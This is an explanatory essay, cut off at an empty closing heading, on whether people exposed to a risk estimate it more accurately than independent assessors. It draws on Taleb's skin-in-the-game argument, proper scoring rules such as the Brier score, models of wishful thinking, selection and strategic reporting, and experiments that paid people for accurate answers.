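# Do those exposed to a risk estimate it more accurately than independent assessors?

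## What does it mean to be exposed to a risk, and when is an estimate accurate?

A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is, and usually also of how bad it would be. An exposed party is someone making such an estimate who would suffer if the harm occurred, such as a family deciding whether its street will flood or a company judging the safety of its own plant. An independent assessor neither gains nor loses by the event or by what they report about it. Popular maxims conflict on whom to believe. One is that people with "skin in the game", who bear the consequences when they are wrong, judge risks better than people who only talk about them, and another is that nobody should grade their own work.

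Much law and professional practice supports the second maxim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for checking the developers of the most advanced AI models, calls for third-party auditors with no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, and cites similar rules in American financial auditing and European aviation certification. The first maxim owes much of its current popularity to Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability. His argument is mostly about other things, though people often cite him for the view that exposure to a risk improves estimates of it.

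### What Taleb and Sandis claim

Taleb and Sandis (2014), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, propose that anyone whose action might harm others, even with a small probability, must bear some of the damage. They call this rule necessary but possibly not sufficient. Their model is the code of Hammurabi, which about 3,800 years ago prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner.

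The mathematical part of the paper concerns the pay of a fund manager who takes a share of the profit in every good period, returns nothing after a bad one, and loses the job at the first large loss. If F is the probability of a good period, the manager's expected pay is roughly the share, times the average gain in a good period, times F/(1 − F). Raising F from 90% to 99% raises that last factor from 9 to 99. The formula does not include the size of the eventual loss, so the manager does best with positions that earn steadily and very rarely suffer a huge loss, even if they lose money on average. Making the manager share in the loss removes this incentive. The derivation holds even if the manager knows the risk exactly.

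The practical case has two parts, deterrence and removal. Removal means that reckless drivers kill themselves and so stop killing others, and that unskilled forecasters who bet their own money go bankrupt and stop forecasting. The paper then turns to ethics, with four of its six sections covering the golden rule and related principles, altruism, moral luck, and duty under uncertainty.

Taleb and Sandis write much less about accuracy. They hold that a builder always knows more than the client and can fool the inspector. This claim concerns private information (what the exposed party knows about its own risk and outsiders do not) and the temptation to hide it. They also complain that forecasters who lose nothing when they are wrong gain by being right often, and so attend to likely small events and neglect unlikely large ones. Their remedy is to make forecasters hold investments that match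 their predictions. But for tail events (rare, extreme outcomes), they accept that neither party may be able to gauge the probabilities, and that the person taking the risk merely knows which of these events will not hurt him. A footnote adds that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies "end up taking more risk because they have skin in the game". Taleb and Sandis do not compare the predictions of exposed and unexposed forecasters with what later happened.

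Taleb (2018) argues in *Skin in the Game*, the book that spread the idea, that people who hand their risks to others never feel their mistakes and so never learn from them. In a talk at Google, Taleb (2019) counted dentists as experts because they see the results of their work, but did not count epidemiologists. Yet Taleb also grants in the book's prologue that individuals learn rather little from their errors. He argues that the system learns instead, by losing its worst members, and calls skin in the game "more filter than deterrence".

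A filter of this kind can raise the average quality of those who remain, but it removes nobody until the disaster has happened. Anyone relying on a particular exposed person's estimate needs to know whether it is accurate before the disaster, and the filter doesn't establish that.

### Three kinds of stake

"Skin in the game" covers several kinds of stake. A stake in the event is a gain or loss that depends on whether the harm occurs. A stake in accuracy is a reward or penalty that depends on how close the estimate comes to the outcome. A stake in the verdict is a gain or loss that depends on what others come to believe about the risk. Four people connected with the same dam have very different combinations of these stakes.

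| | Stake in the event | Stake in accuracy | Stake in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident below the dam | Home, perhaps life | Indirect: a good estimate helps if she can move or prepare | Her house loses value if buyers think the dam unsafe |
| Owner of the dam | The dam, its revenue, damages owed to others | Indirect: a good estimate helps in planning repairs | Licence, repair orders, insurance premium |
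| Insurer | Pays the claims | Strong: too low a premium loses money, too high a premium loses the customer | Gains if customers overrate the risk |
| Inspector on a fixed fee | None, if he lives elsewhere | None, unless someone later checks his reports | None, if the owner has no say in hiring him |

The resident seems to be the purest case of exposure, but even she has a reason to want a particular answer. If she owns her house, she would like the neighbours and the bank to think the dam is safe. If she rents and wants the authorities to repair the dam, she benefits when they think it is dangerous, though the water threatens her equally in both cases.

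The owner's stake in the event is limited, since a company cannot lose more than it has, while the damage downstream may be many times that. The insurer comes closest to having a stake in accuracy, but only if it insures many dams. An insurer of a thousand dams finds out within some years whether its premiums are wrong, while an insurer of one may never find out.

The inspector's fixed fee gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to climb down into the drainage gallery and look. If the owner chooses next year's inspector, this year's inspector has a stake in the verdict even though his fee is fixed, because he may lose the next contract if his report is severe. He then has a conflict of interest, which means he has a stake in the verdict while his task is to report truthfully.

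The two maxims are not simple opposites, because they concern different stakes. Taleb's rule gives risk-takers a stake in whether the event happens, while the auditor's rule removes any stake in what the assessment concludes. Neither rule directly rewards anyone for an accurate estimate.

### Kinds of independence

Independence, like exposure, takes several forms. Assessors are financially independent if the verdict does not affect their income, and organisationally independent if they answer to someone other than the people under review and decide what to examine. They are intellectually independent if they reach their own view without having committed to an answer beforehand or borrowing the assumptions of the people under review.

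An assessor can be independent in one respect but not in another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, an early-1990s account of how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office that was organisationally independent of the Shuttle programme but not financially independent. It reported to the director of the Johnson Space Center but drew part of its funds from the programme. In medicine, a professor with no industry income may sit on a panel that weighs her own published trials. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* treats this as a threat to the panel's judgement in its own right.

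The effect of such conflicts on a verdict is less certain than the rules against them might suggest. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review, which estimated that favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely where conflicts existed. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the result is compatible with no effect.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence rather than treating it as a yes-or-no question. Their grades for control of the auditor rise from self-review, to a second team in the same reporting line, to an outside firm that the audited party pays, to an auditor with enforceable rights of access whom someone else appoints and pays. They grade shared tools and models separately, because reviewers who depend on the same components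 tend to miss the same faults. They use a formula from survey sampling, in which n reviewers whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than two. They developed this for AI auditors, but the formula would also apply to dam engineers who all trust the same flood model.

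Distance also has drawbacks. US Air Force staff told the National Academies committee that the further reviewers were from the developers' daily work, the later their findings arrived. More independent assessors often know less about the system, and the usual way to find out whether independence or knowledge matters more in a given field is to compare estimates with outcomes.

### Measuring accuracy

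Good probability estimates have both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 2% of the dams that an assessor gives a 2% chance of failure should fail. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 dams fail. One assessor knows only the base rate, the frequency of failure in comparable past cases, and gives every dam a 2% chance of failing. These estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't discriminate at all between the dams that fail and those that don't. Another assessor identifies 100 dams as weak and gives each a 40% chance of failing, and gives each of the other 900 a 4% chance. All 20 failures are among the 100 weak dams. This assessor discriminates well but badly overstates the risk for both groups, since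 20% of the weak dams fail and none of the others do.

Forecasters use scoring rules to combine both properties into one number, and they want these rules to be proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the standard definition, under which a rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Someone graded by a strictly proper rule therefore expects to score best by reporting what they believe. Counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 1% and 10% get the same score.

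The Brier score and the logarithmic score both pass this test. The Brier score is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is −ln f when the event happens and −ln(1 − f) when it does not. Lower scores are better on both.

On the 1,000 dams, the assessor who estimated 2% for every dam has a Brier score of 0.0196, and the one who identified the weak dams has a score of 0.0214 (lower is better). Halving all of the second assessor's estimates improves that score to 0.0164. An outsider with a table of base rates could make this correction, but no one could tell which dams are weak from a uniform estimate of 2%.

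Brier scores from different sets of cases cannot be compared directly. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even perfect forecasts of events with a probability near one half score about 0.25, where lower is better. An assessor of rare disasters can score better than that without any skill.

Rare events cause a worse problem. Suppose a disaster happens in 2% of cases and a forecaster gives the same probability, f, every time. If p is the true probability, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is tiny when f and p are both small, so the forecast's accuracy barely affects the score.

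| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0260 | 0.149 |
| 2% (true) | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 1% | 0.0197 | 0.102 |
| 0.001% | 0.0200 | 0.230 |

The honest forecast of 2% must score best in both columns, but the two rules rank the wrong forecasts differently. A forecast of 0.001% understates the danger two thousandfold but adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score, while a forecast of 10% overstates it fivefold and adds sixteen times as much. Under the logarithmic rule, the 0.001% forecast is the worst of the four by a wide margin.

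Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gave a starker example of the problem. For an event with a probability of one in ten, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 25%. He wanted meteorologists to replace it with a score based on likelihood, which amounts to the logarithmic score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) accepts the Brier score where overconfidence does little harm. That is unlikely to be the case for people living below a dam.

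The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for something that then happens. This is meant to discourage forecasts of zero for rare disasters, but an infinite penalty is awkward, and the obvious fix is to cap it. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that a rule which treats every probability below one in a thousand as one in a thousand is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of a disaster is one in 10,000 would then get the best expected score by reporting zero.

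### Risks that have never materialised

These figures are averages over many cases. With a 2% risk and only 50 cases, there is a 36% chance that no disaster occurs, and then the lowest forecast scores best under either rule, even if it was far too low. For rarer events, the record provides almost no evidence for choosing between estimates. A dam with a yearly failure probability of one in 1,000 has a 95% chance of standing for 50 years, compared with 99.5% if the probability is one in 10,000. Rival estimates of the Space Shuttle's danger could be tested only because the Shuttle flew many times and two orbiters were lost.

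Taleb himself rejects this kind of scoring for the most extreme risks. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), which he wrote with three co-authors in reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, argues that for pandemics and wars a small error in the probability can go with an unlimited error in the size of the harm, so yes-or-no forecasts test the wrong thing. Tetlock's group had challenged Taleb and his co-authors to be open about the results of their own investment strategies, and they replied that trading records can hide tail risks too. That may well be right, but it is as much a problem for the first maxim as for forecasting tournaments, because if records can't reveal who judges extreme risks well, they can't show that exposed people do.

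Estimates of very rare events, such as a dam collapse, can only be tested indirectly. An assessor can give probabilities for more common events that can lead to a collapse, such as a jammed spillway gate or seepage above a set level, and those can be graded with the Brier or logarithmic score. But accuracy on common events may not carry over to rare ones, since someone may estimate gate failures well and have no idea how likely an earthquake is.

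Checking an estimate for internal consistency is easier. The chance of failure within ten years cannot be smaller than the chance within one year, and a dam cannot be safer than a single part whose failure would bring it down. Another check is to change the assumptions slightly and see how much the estimate moves. Taleb and Sandis claim that small errors in a model's settings can turn a probability of one in a million into one in 50, and give the nuclear plant at Fukushima as their example. An estimate this sensitive deserves little trust, whoever made it. But consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because an assessor who gives every disaster a probability of zero is perfectly consistent.

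Later evidence can also help us judge an estimate even if no disaster happens. If engineers drill into the dam's foundation and find a cavity, they have not shown that the dam would have failed, and an estimate of one in a million might still have been reasonable given what people knew at the time. How well the finding tests the estimate depends largely on whether the assessor wrote down beforehand what the drill was likely to find.

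## Why might a stake improve an estimate, and why might it distort one?

People with a stake in a risk may know more about it and think harder about it, which brings their estimate closer to the truth whether it started too high or too low. But a stake can also distort an estimate. Wishful thinking usually lowers the estimate of a harm, and so does selection, because people who think a risk is small are more likely to take it. People may also shift the figure they report towards whatever answer benefits them. When forecasters are paid for accuracy, those who fear a loss can hedge against it by reporting a higher risk than they believe.

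### Private information and effort

A dam's owner sees the seepage readings, knows which repairs the company has put off, and hears from the operators which gate sticks. Such private information mainly improves discrimination, the ability to tell weak dams from sound ones.

This advantage comes from access, which a person can have without being exposed to the risk. A dam's maintenance engineer who retires next month to another valley knows as much about the dam as its owner does, but will lose nothing if it fails. A resident below the dam may lose her life, but has never been inside it. People who run hazardous plants often own them or work in them, so it is easy to mistake the effect of access for an effect of exposure.

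Effort depends more directly on the stake. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, warn that a forecaster with no stake in an event may have had no reason to find out about it. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) also models knowledge as something an expert must spend resources to acquire. Its example is an investment banker who has little idea what a company is worth until she has her research team investigate it.

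But a large stake gives someone little reason to work on an estimate unless the answer could change what they do. Suppose a resident would lose 100 if the dam failed, and could avoid the loss by moving away at a cost of 5. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the dam is sound, with a 1% risk of failure, and a 10% chance that it is weak, with a 20% risk. That makes the overall risk 2.9%, so staying costs her 2.9 on average, less than moving, and she stays. If she could find out whether the dam was sound or weak, she would move only if it were weak, and her average cost would fall to 1.4, so finding out is worth 1.5 to her.

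If moving cost her 25, she would stay even below a weak dam, where her expected loss is 20. Learning whether the dam is weak would then be worth nothing to her, though she would still lose 100 in a collapse. Even when moving is cheap, she only needs to know whether the risk is above 5%, so learning whether it is 12% or 20% would not change her decision. And if a thousand households live below the same dam, each may leave the investigation to the others.

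### Wishful thinking

Economists usually assume that accurate beliefs serve people best because they lead to better decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, point out that people also enjoy or dread the future before it arrives. Someone who expects things to go well is happier today, even if she is wrong. In their model, each person holds the beliefs that maximise her average well-being over time, counting both the anticipation and the outcome. She doesn't consciously choose these beliefs or know that they are biased.

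In the version with two periods, well-being is proportional to

½ Σ q(s)u(s) + ½ Σ p(s)u(s)

where s runs over the possible outcomes, u is how good each one is for her, q is her own probability and p is the true one. The first half is anticipation and the second is what she gets on average. Her beliefs also determine her decisions, which affect u in both halves.

Suppose someone exposed to a risk starts with accurate beliefs and shifts a little probability from a bad outcome to a good one. She feels better about the future in proportion to the shift. Her decisions get slightly worse, but near the best decision a small error does almost no harm, and the harm grows only with the square of the shift. A little optimism therefore usually leaves her better off.

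If the resident who would lose 100, or could move for 5, believes that the risk is zero, she stays, dreads nothing and loses 100p on average, where p is the true risk. If she believes that it is above 5%, she moves, losing 5 in anticipation and 5 from the move itself. Denial therefore gives her higher well-being whenever the true risk is below 10%, although someone who judged the risk accurately and cared only about outcomes would move at 5%. Denial does no harm below 5%, since she would have stayed anyway, but between 5% and 10% it leads her to stay when she should leave. Above 10%, the model predicts that she will believe the risk is high enough to move, though her estimate may still be wrong.

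The model predicts accuracy when a mistaken belief would lead to harmful decisions and bring little comfort. A larger stake does not guarantee accuracy, because it makes mistakes more harmful but also makes the truth more unpleasant. If the loss and the cost of moving both rose tenfold, the resident would still deny every risk below 10%. A cheap way to avoid the harm improves accuracy more. If she could move for 1, she would deny only risks below 2%.

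Brunnermeier and Parker cite psychological experiments in which people were most optimistic when their answers did not affect their pay. They also mention that weather forecasters and the people who set published gambling odds make very accurate predictions. This supports the view that a stake in accuracy helps, but it is weak evidence about a stake in the event, because a weather forecaster seldom loses much in the storm.

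In the model, people with money at stake can also disagree widely. In one example, an investment has a 75% chance of doing well. At the market price, 78% of investors believe the chance is 82% and buy, while the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against it. Nobody holds the correct belief, since each investor is optimistic about their own position.

Brunnermeier and Parker describe an earlier model by George Akerlof and William Dickens in which workers in a hazardous industry play down the hazards to avoid being afraid, and may then do without safety equipment. In both models people bend their beliefs because it makes them feel better. In Brunnermeier and Parker's basic version, almost nothing limits this except the harm from bad decisions, so a person can believe that a possible disaster is impossible. They accept that real beliefs may be harder to distort. Their model also gives the resident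 no reason to exaggerate a danger, so it cannot explain why some frightened people do.

### Selection

People who take a risk may underestimate it even if nobody in the population is biased. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considers someone who chooses the action that looks most likely to succeed. Every estimate contains some error, and an action is more likely to look best if its chances have been overestimated. On average, people therefore overestimate the chances of whatever they choose. Van den Steen shows that the same process leads them to credit their successes to their own choice and blame their failures on outside causes, which would make it harder to learn from failure.

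The problem grows when many people could each take the same risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) studies groups in which any member can act alone in a way that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for the group, and each acts if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. If the true value is negative and each member independently has a probability p of judging it positive, the probability that at least one of N members acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then acts 16% of the time, but at least one member of a group of five does so 58% of the time. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often someone who overestimated the item's value.

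To see what this does to a risk estimate, suppose ten teams each assess the same hazardous project, and the true risk of disaster is 1 in 100. It is convenient to measure the estimates as powers of ten, so that 1 in 100 is −2 and 1 in 1,000 is −3. On this scale the teams' estimates are unbiased, with a normal distribution around −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of them fall between 1 in 32 and 1 in 316. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The most optimistic team's estimate is therefore expected at about

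−2 − (1.54 × 0.5) = −2.77

or about 1 in 590. If that is the team that goes ahead, the party that takes the risk thinks it is about six times smaller than it is.

| Number of teams | Typical lowest estimate (true risk: 1 in 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 190 |
| 10 | 1 in 590 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,800 |

A safety threshold doesn't remove the problem. If each team proceeds only when it puts the risk below 1 in 500, any given team will wrongly proceed about 8% of the time, but at least one of the ten will do so about 57% of the time.

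These figures apply if the teams' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the teams share data and models, the lowest estimate is typically about 1 in 350. Shared errors make a panel of reviewers less useful (see the previous section), but they also make it less likely that one team will be far more optimistic than the others.

A team that knew it was the most optimistic of ten could correct for this by multiplying its estimate of the risk by about six. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a similar correction for their own model, but doubt that people could usually carry it out. In their simulations, letting the tallest member of the group decide works nearly as well. Height has nothing to do with optimism, so the tallest member is as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it. An independent assessor has the same advantage if nobody picked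 her for her views. But if a client collects ten estimates and publishes the lowest, it will be as biased as the most optimistic team's.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply to Bostrom and colleagues, notes that they concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform to the group. This is a serious objection to the advice, but the arithmetic still holds for unbiased estimates. If most people exaggerate a danger, however, the most optimistic estimate may well be the closest to the truth. In the example, if the ten estimates were centred on 1 in 17, the lowest would be about right.

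Selection also works against the filter that Taleb describes, because it draws overoptimistic people into risky activities before any disaster can remove them. This selection does not affect people who never chose their exposure. A family that bought a cheap house in the valley after the dam was built may be there because it underestimated the danger, unlike a family that already lived there.

### Strategic reporting

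An exposed party may have an accurate estimate and report something else. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this problem for a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. The sender faces no penalty for misreporting, and the receiver cannot check what the sender says. Economists call such statements cheap talk. If the two want different actions, the sender can convey only which of several ranges contains the truth.

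For example, a dam's owner might report its danger to a safety regulator. The true danger is a score from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely beforehand. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to equal that score, and the owner wants them 0.1 less strict. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants. If the regulator believed exact scores, the owner of a dam that scored 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the owner would subtract more, and exact figures would become useless.

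The owner can still report truthfully if the report is vaguer. He can call the danger "low" for scores below 0.7 and "high" for scores above it, and the regulator then sets strictness at the average score for that range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a score of exactly 0.7 the owner would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so he does not gain by lying. At lower scores he prefers the lenient response, and at higher scores he prefers the strict one because the lenient one would be much too lenient. Three ranges do not work when the gap between the strictness each of them wants is 0.1. Five ranges can work with a gap of 0.02, and with a gap of 0.25 or more the owner can convey nothing.

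Crawford and Sobel show that, if both sides settle on the most informative arrangement, communication improves as their interests become closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such arrangements exist and confirmed the result.

The regulator in this model knows what the owner wants and allows for it when reading the report, so his estimate is less detailed but not biased on average. The owner may also be worse off, because he can't prove that his dam scores 0.1 and not 0.6. A regulator who doesn't know about the owner's interest can be misled into setting rules that are too lenient.

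How useful an exposed party's private information is to others depends largely on whether they can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If dam owners can show a regulator genuine inspection records, those with safe dams have a reason to do so, and the regulator can be suspicious of any who refuse. The owners' information can then be useful to the regulator even if their interests differ.

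### Hedging

A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports only under conditions that an exposed party often does not meet. Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, examined scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes as ways to elicit a probability from an expert who has other money riding on the event. All three methods reveal the expert's true belief if an extra dollar is worth the same to her however rich she is. But for most people an extra dollar is worth more when they are poor, and a stake in the event can then give the expert a reason to report a probability that differs from her belief under all three methods.

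Suppose an experimenter pays the resident a small sum according to the Brier score. If she reports a probability r, she receives e × [1 − (1 − r)²] if the dam fails and e × (1 − r²) if it does not, where e is small. Her actual belief is p. Raising r slightly gains her 2e(1 − r) if the dam fails and costs her 2er if it holds. Let u′(bad) be the value to her of an extra dollar after a failure, and u′(good) its value if the dam holds. At the best report, the expected gain equals the expected cost:

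p × (1 − r) × u′(bad) = (1 − p) × r × u′(good)

Rearranging this gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(bad)/u′(good)

Her reported odds equal her true odds multiplied by the ratio of the value of money in the bad state to its value in the good state. The payments also affect her wealth, but this effect disappears as e becomes small.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to wealth. If the resident has $100, would lose $50 in a failure and believes the risk is 10%, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a failure. She therefore reports odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%, instead of the 1 to 9 she believes. The higher report works as a small insurance policy because it increases her payment from the scoring rule if a failure happens.

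| Effect of a failure on someone with wealth of 100 | Best report if they believe the risk is 10% |
|---|---|
| Gains 50 | 7% |
| No effect | 10% |
| Loses 10 | 11% |
| Loses 50 | 18% |
| Loses 90 | 53% |

A stake in the event can therefore push a reported risk up. Making the payment smaller does not solve this. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had suggested that small payments would let experimenters ignore the expert's attitude to money, but Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the rest of the expert's wealth must also be independent of the event.

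Insurance changes the result again, because the best report can then depend on the premium instead of the resident's belief. Suppose she can buy as much cover as she likes at a premium of 12 cents per dollar. She buys until an extra dollar of cover is just worth its price, and then her best report is 12%. She would report 12% whether she believed the risk was 9% or 11%, as long as she bought some cover but not enough to replace the whole loss. Armantier and Treich find the same pattern for people who can bet on the event they are forecasting. Over a range of beliefs, their best report depends only on the odds of the bet.

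The published version of their paper (2013) extends the theory to all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse people. The experiment, run in Burkina Faso in 2009, had 301 participants, mostly university students. They judged 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%, and most groups received real payments under a quadratic scoring rule. Two groups also received a bonus if the event happened, equal to half the maximum scoring payment in one group and twice the maximum in the other. The theory predicts that such a bonus lowers the reported probability, just as a loss raises it.

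Armantier and Treich found that reports fell, and fell further with the larger bonus, but by less than the theory predicted. They found no obvious difference for the least likely events. That weakens the case for applying the 18% figure to real disasters, which are usually rare and involve losses instead of bonuses. Similarly, participants who could bet on an event bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them.

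Larger rewards for accuracy did not help either. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the scoring payments by ten, participants moved their reports further towards 50%, which reduced the difference between their possible payments. Participants who received a flat fee gave less biased but more erratic answers. In principle, an experimenter who knew a person's wealth, stake and attitude to money could infer their belief from their report, but outsiders seldom know all three. Armantier and Treich know of no reward scheme that directly solves the problem.

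### When each mechanism should dominate

These accounts lead to different predictions about where exposed parties will do better or worse than independent assessors.

| Mechanism | Should dominate when | What the evidence should then show |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Outsiders cannot see the relevant facts | Exposed parties discriminate better, until outsiders get the same data |
| Effort | A better estimate could change an important decision | Accuracy rises with the value of that decision, even if the possible loss stays the same |
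| Wishful thinking | The truth is unpleasant and errors have little effect on decisions | People underestimate the harm even in private, and even if they did not choose the risk |
| Selection | Many people could take the risk and their estimates vary widely | Those who take it gave lower estimates beforehand than those who declined |
| Strategic reporting | Others act on a report they cannot check | Public reports are vaguer than private ones, or lean towards the speaker's interest |
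| Hedging | Someone pays for accuracy and the forecaster has a large uninsured loss | Reported risks exceed beliefs, by more as the uninsured loss grows |

A low estimate from an exposed party could come from wishful thinking, selection or strategic reporting. Researchers can rule out selection by assigning the stake at random, and they can reduce the incentive to report strategically by keeping answers confidential and ensuring they don't affect what others do. If exposed parties still underestimate the risk under both conditions, that is better evidence of wishful thinking.

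Paying participants for accuracy can hide that evidence. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but wishful thinking has lowered the resident's belief to 5%. If she has wealth of 100 and could lose 50, her best report under a small quadratic payment is 9.5%. An experimenter comparing this report with the true risk would conclude that she was almost perfectly accurate.

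## Do people estimate better when money or pain depends on it?

Many experiments have paid people for accuracy, which usually made them try harder but often did not make them more accurate. Fewer experiments have given people a stake in the event they were judging. In one recent series, people who faced an electric shock or a loss of money were worse at recognising the signs of it.

### Rewards for accuracy

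Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared no pay, low pay and high pay for good performance. The most common result was no change in average performance, though higher pay often made the answers less scattered. When pay did help, the improvement usually came from paying something instead of nothing, and raising a modest payment tended to add little. They call the review informal because they chose the studies partly from those they already knew and counted results without pooling the data. Such a count can miss real improvements that are too small for any single study to detect.

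Their explanation is that paying people makes them try harder, which only helps those who have the right skills for the task. Libby and Lipe, for example, showed participants 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company and paid some of them for each one they remembered. The paid group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for the unpaid group. When participants only had to recognise the items on a list, the paid group did hardly any better, with 16.3 compared with 15.8.

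Extra effort can even make predictions less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from grades which of 20 students had won honours. They supplied a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66% right, while participants paid ten cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63%. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth say that such findings of harm need replication. A dam owner might make the same mistake by studying his own dam so closely that he ignores a table of how often similar dams fail.

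A common objection to these experiments is that the payments were too small to matter. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The bonus for a correct answer was nothing, $1.30 or $130, and the largest bonus was more than the median participant earned in a month. They tested four well-known errors:

- ignoring base rates
- letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate
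- failing to check the cases that could disprove a rule
- giving the quick but wrong answer to a trick question

They presented the tasks on base rates and on rules in both an abstract and a more familiar form, making six tasks in all.

Participants offered $130 spent about 40% longer on each question than those offered $1.30, but in five of the six tasks the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly. The samples were large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Even with a month's income at stake, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong. Participants clearly improved only on the trick questions, probably because a second look is often enough to catch the mistake. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to rise by 25% with the small bonus and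 by another 25% with the large one.

The questions on base rates come closest to estimating a risk. In one, participants read that 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. They then estimated how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The answer is about 7.8%, because healthy women are so numerous that most positive results come from them. Only 11% of answers to this and a similar question were within five percentage points of the truth. That share rose to 26% when the experimenters gave the same information as counts of women, with a diagram. Multiplying the bonus by a hundred had no clear effect on either version.

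In these tasks, people with a stake have little chance to gather private information that could improve their estimates. The students could not get any more facts, whereas a worried dam owner can pay someone to drill into the foundations. The same limitation applies to Armantier and Treich's dice experiment.

### Real money, play money and simply asking

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that would pay $100 trades at $60, the price implies a roughly 60% chance of the event. Economists tend to trust bets more than opinions because anyone with better information can profit by trading on it, which moves the price towards their estimate.

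Real money does not seem to be essential. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) cites *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) as evidence that play-money markets can be as accurate as real-money ones. Players in play-money markets still have a stake in accuracy, because they compete for prestige.

Dana and colleagues compared betting with asking people for their estimates. They studied 535 volunteers whom a forecasting tournament had randomly assigned to a prediction market. The volunteers traded on 113 questions about world events, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date. Before each trade, they had to state how likely they thought the event was, so the same people with the same information produced both a market price and a set of stated beliefs.

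| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on people with good records | 0.217 |
| The same, moved further towards 0% or 100% | 0.210 |
| Average of the last forecast and the market price | 0.210 |

These scores run from 0 to 2 because Dana and colleagues counted the error on both "yes" and "no". The fully adjusted beliefs did slightly better than the prices, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Combining beliefs and prices was significantly better than using prices alone, so people's stated beliefs contained useful information that their trades had not conveyed. Stated beliefs did better than prices when the outcome was months away but worse just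 before it.

Much of the improvement came from giving more weight to people who had been right before. A market does something similar, because traders who bet badly run out of money and lose their influence on the price. Weighting people by their record is a version of Taleb's filter, but a scorekeeper can do it without ruining anyone, provided there are enough past forecasts to score.

The experiment did not test whether money improves forecasts. Participants received a $250 gift card for forecasting at least 25 events, regardless of accuracy, and competed for a place on a leaderboard. They were unusually educated and keen, and few of them probably had much to gain or lose from the events. They were therefore close to independent assessors with a modest stake in accuracy, and they had no reason to misreport their beliefs.

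### Answering to an audience

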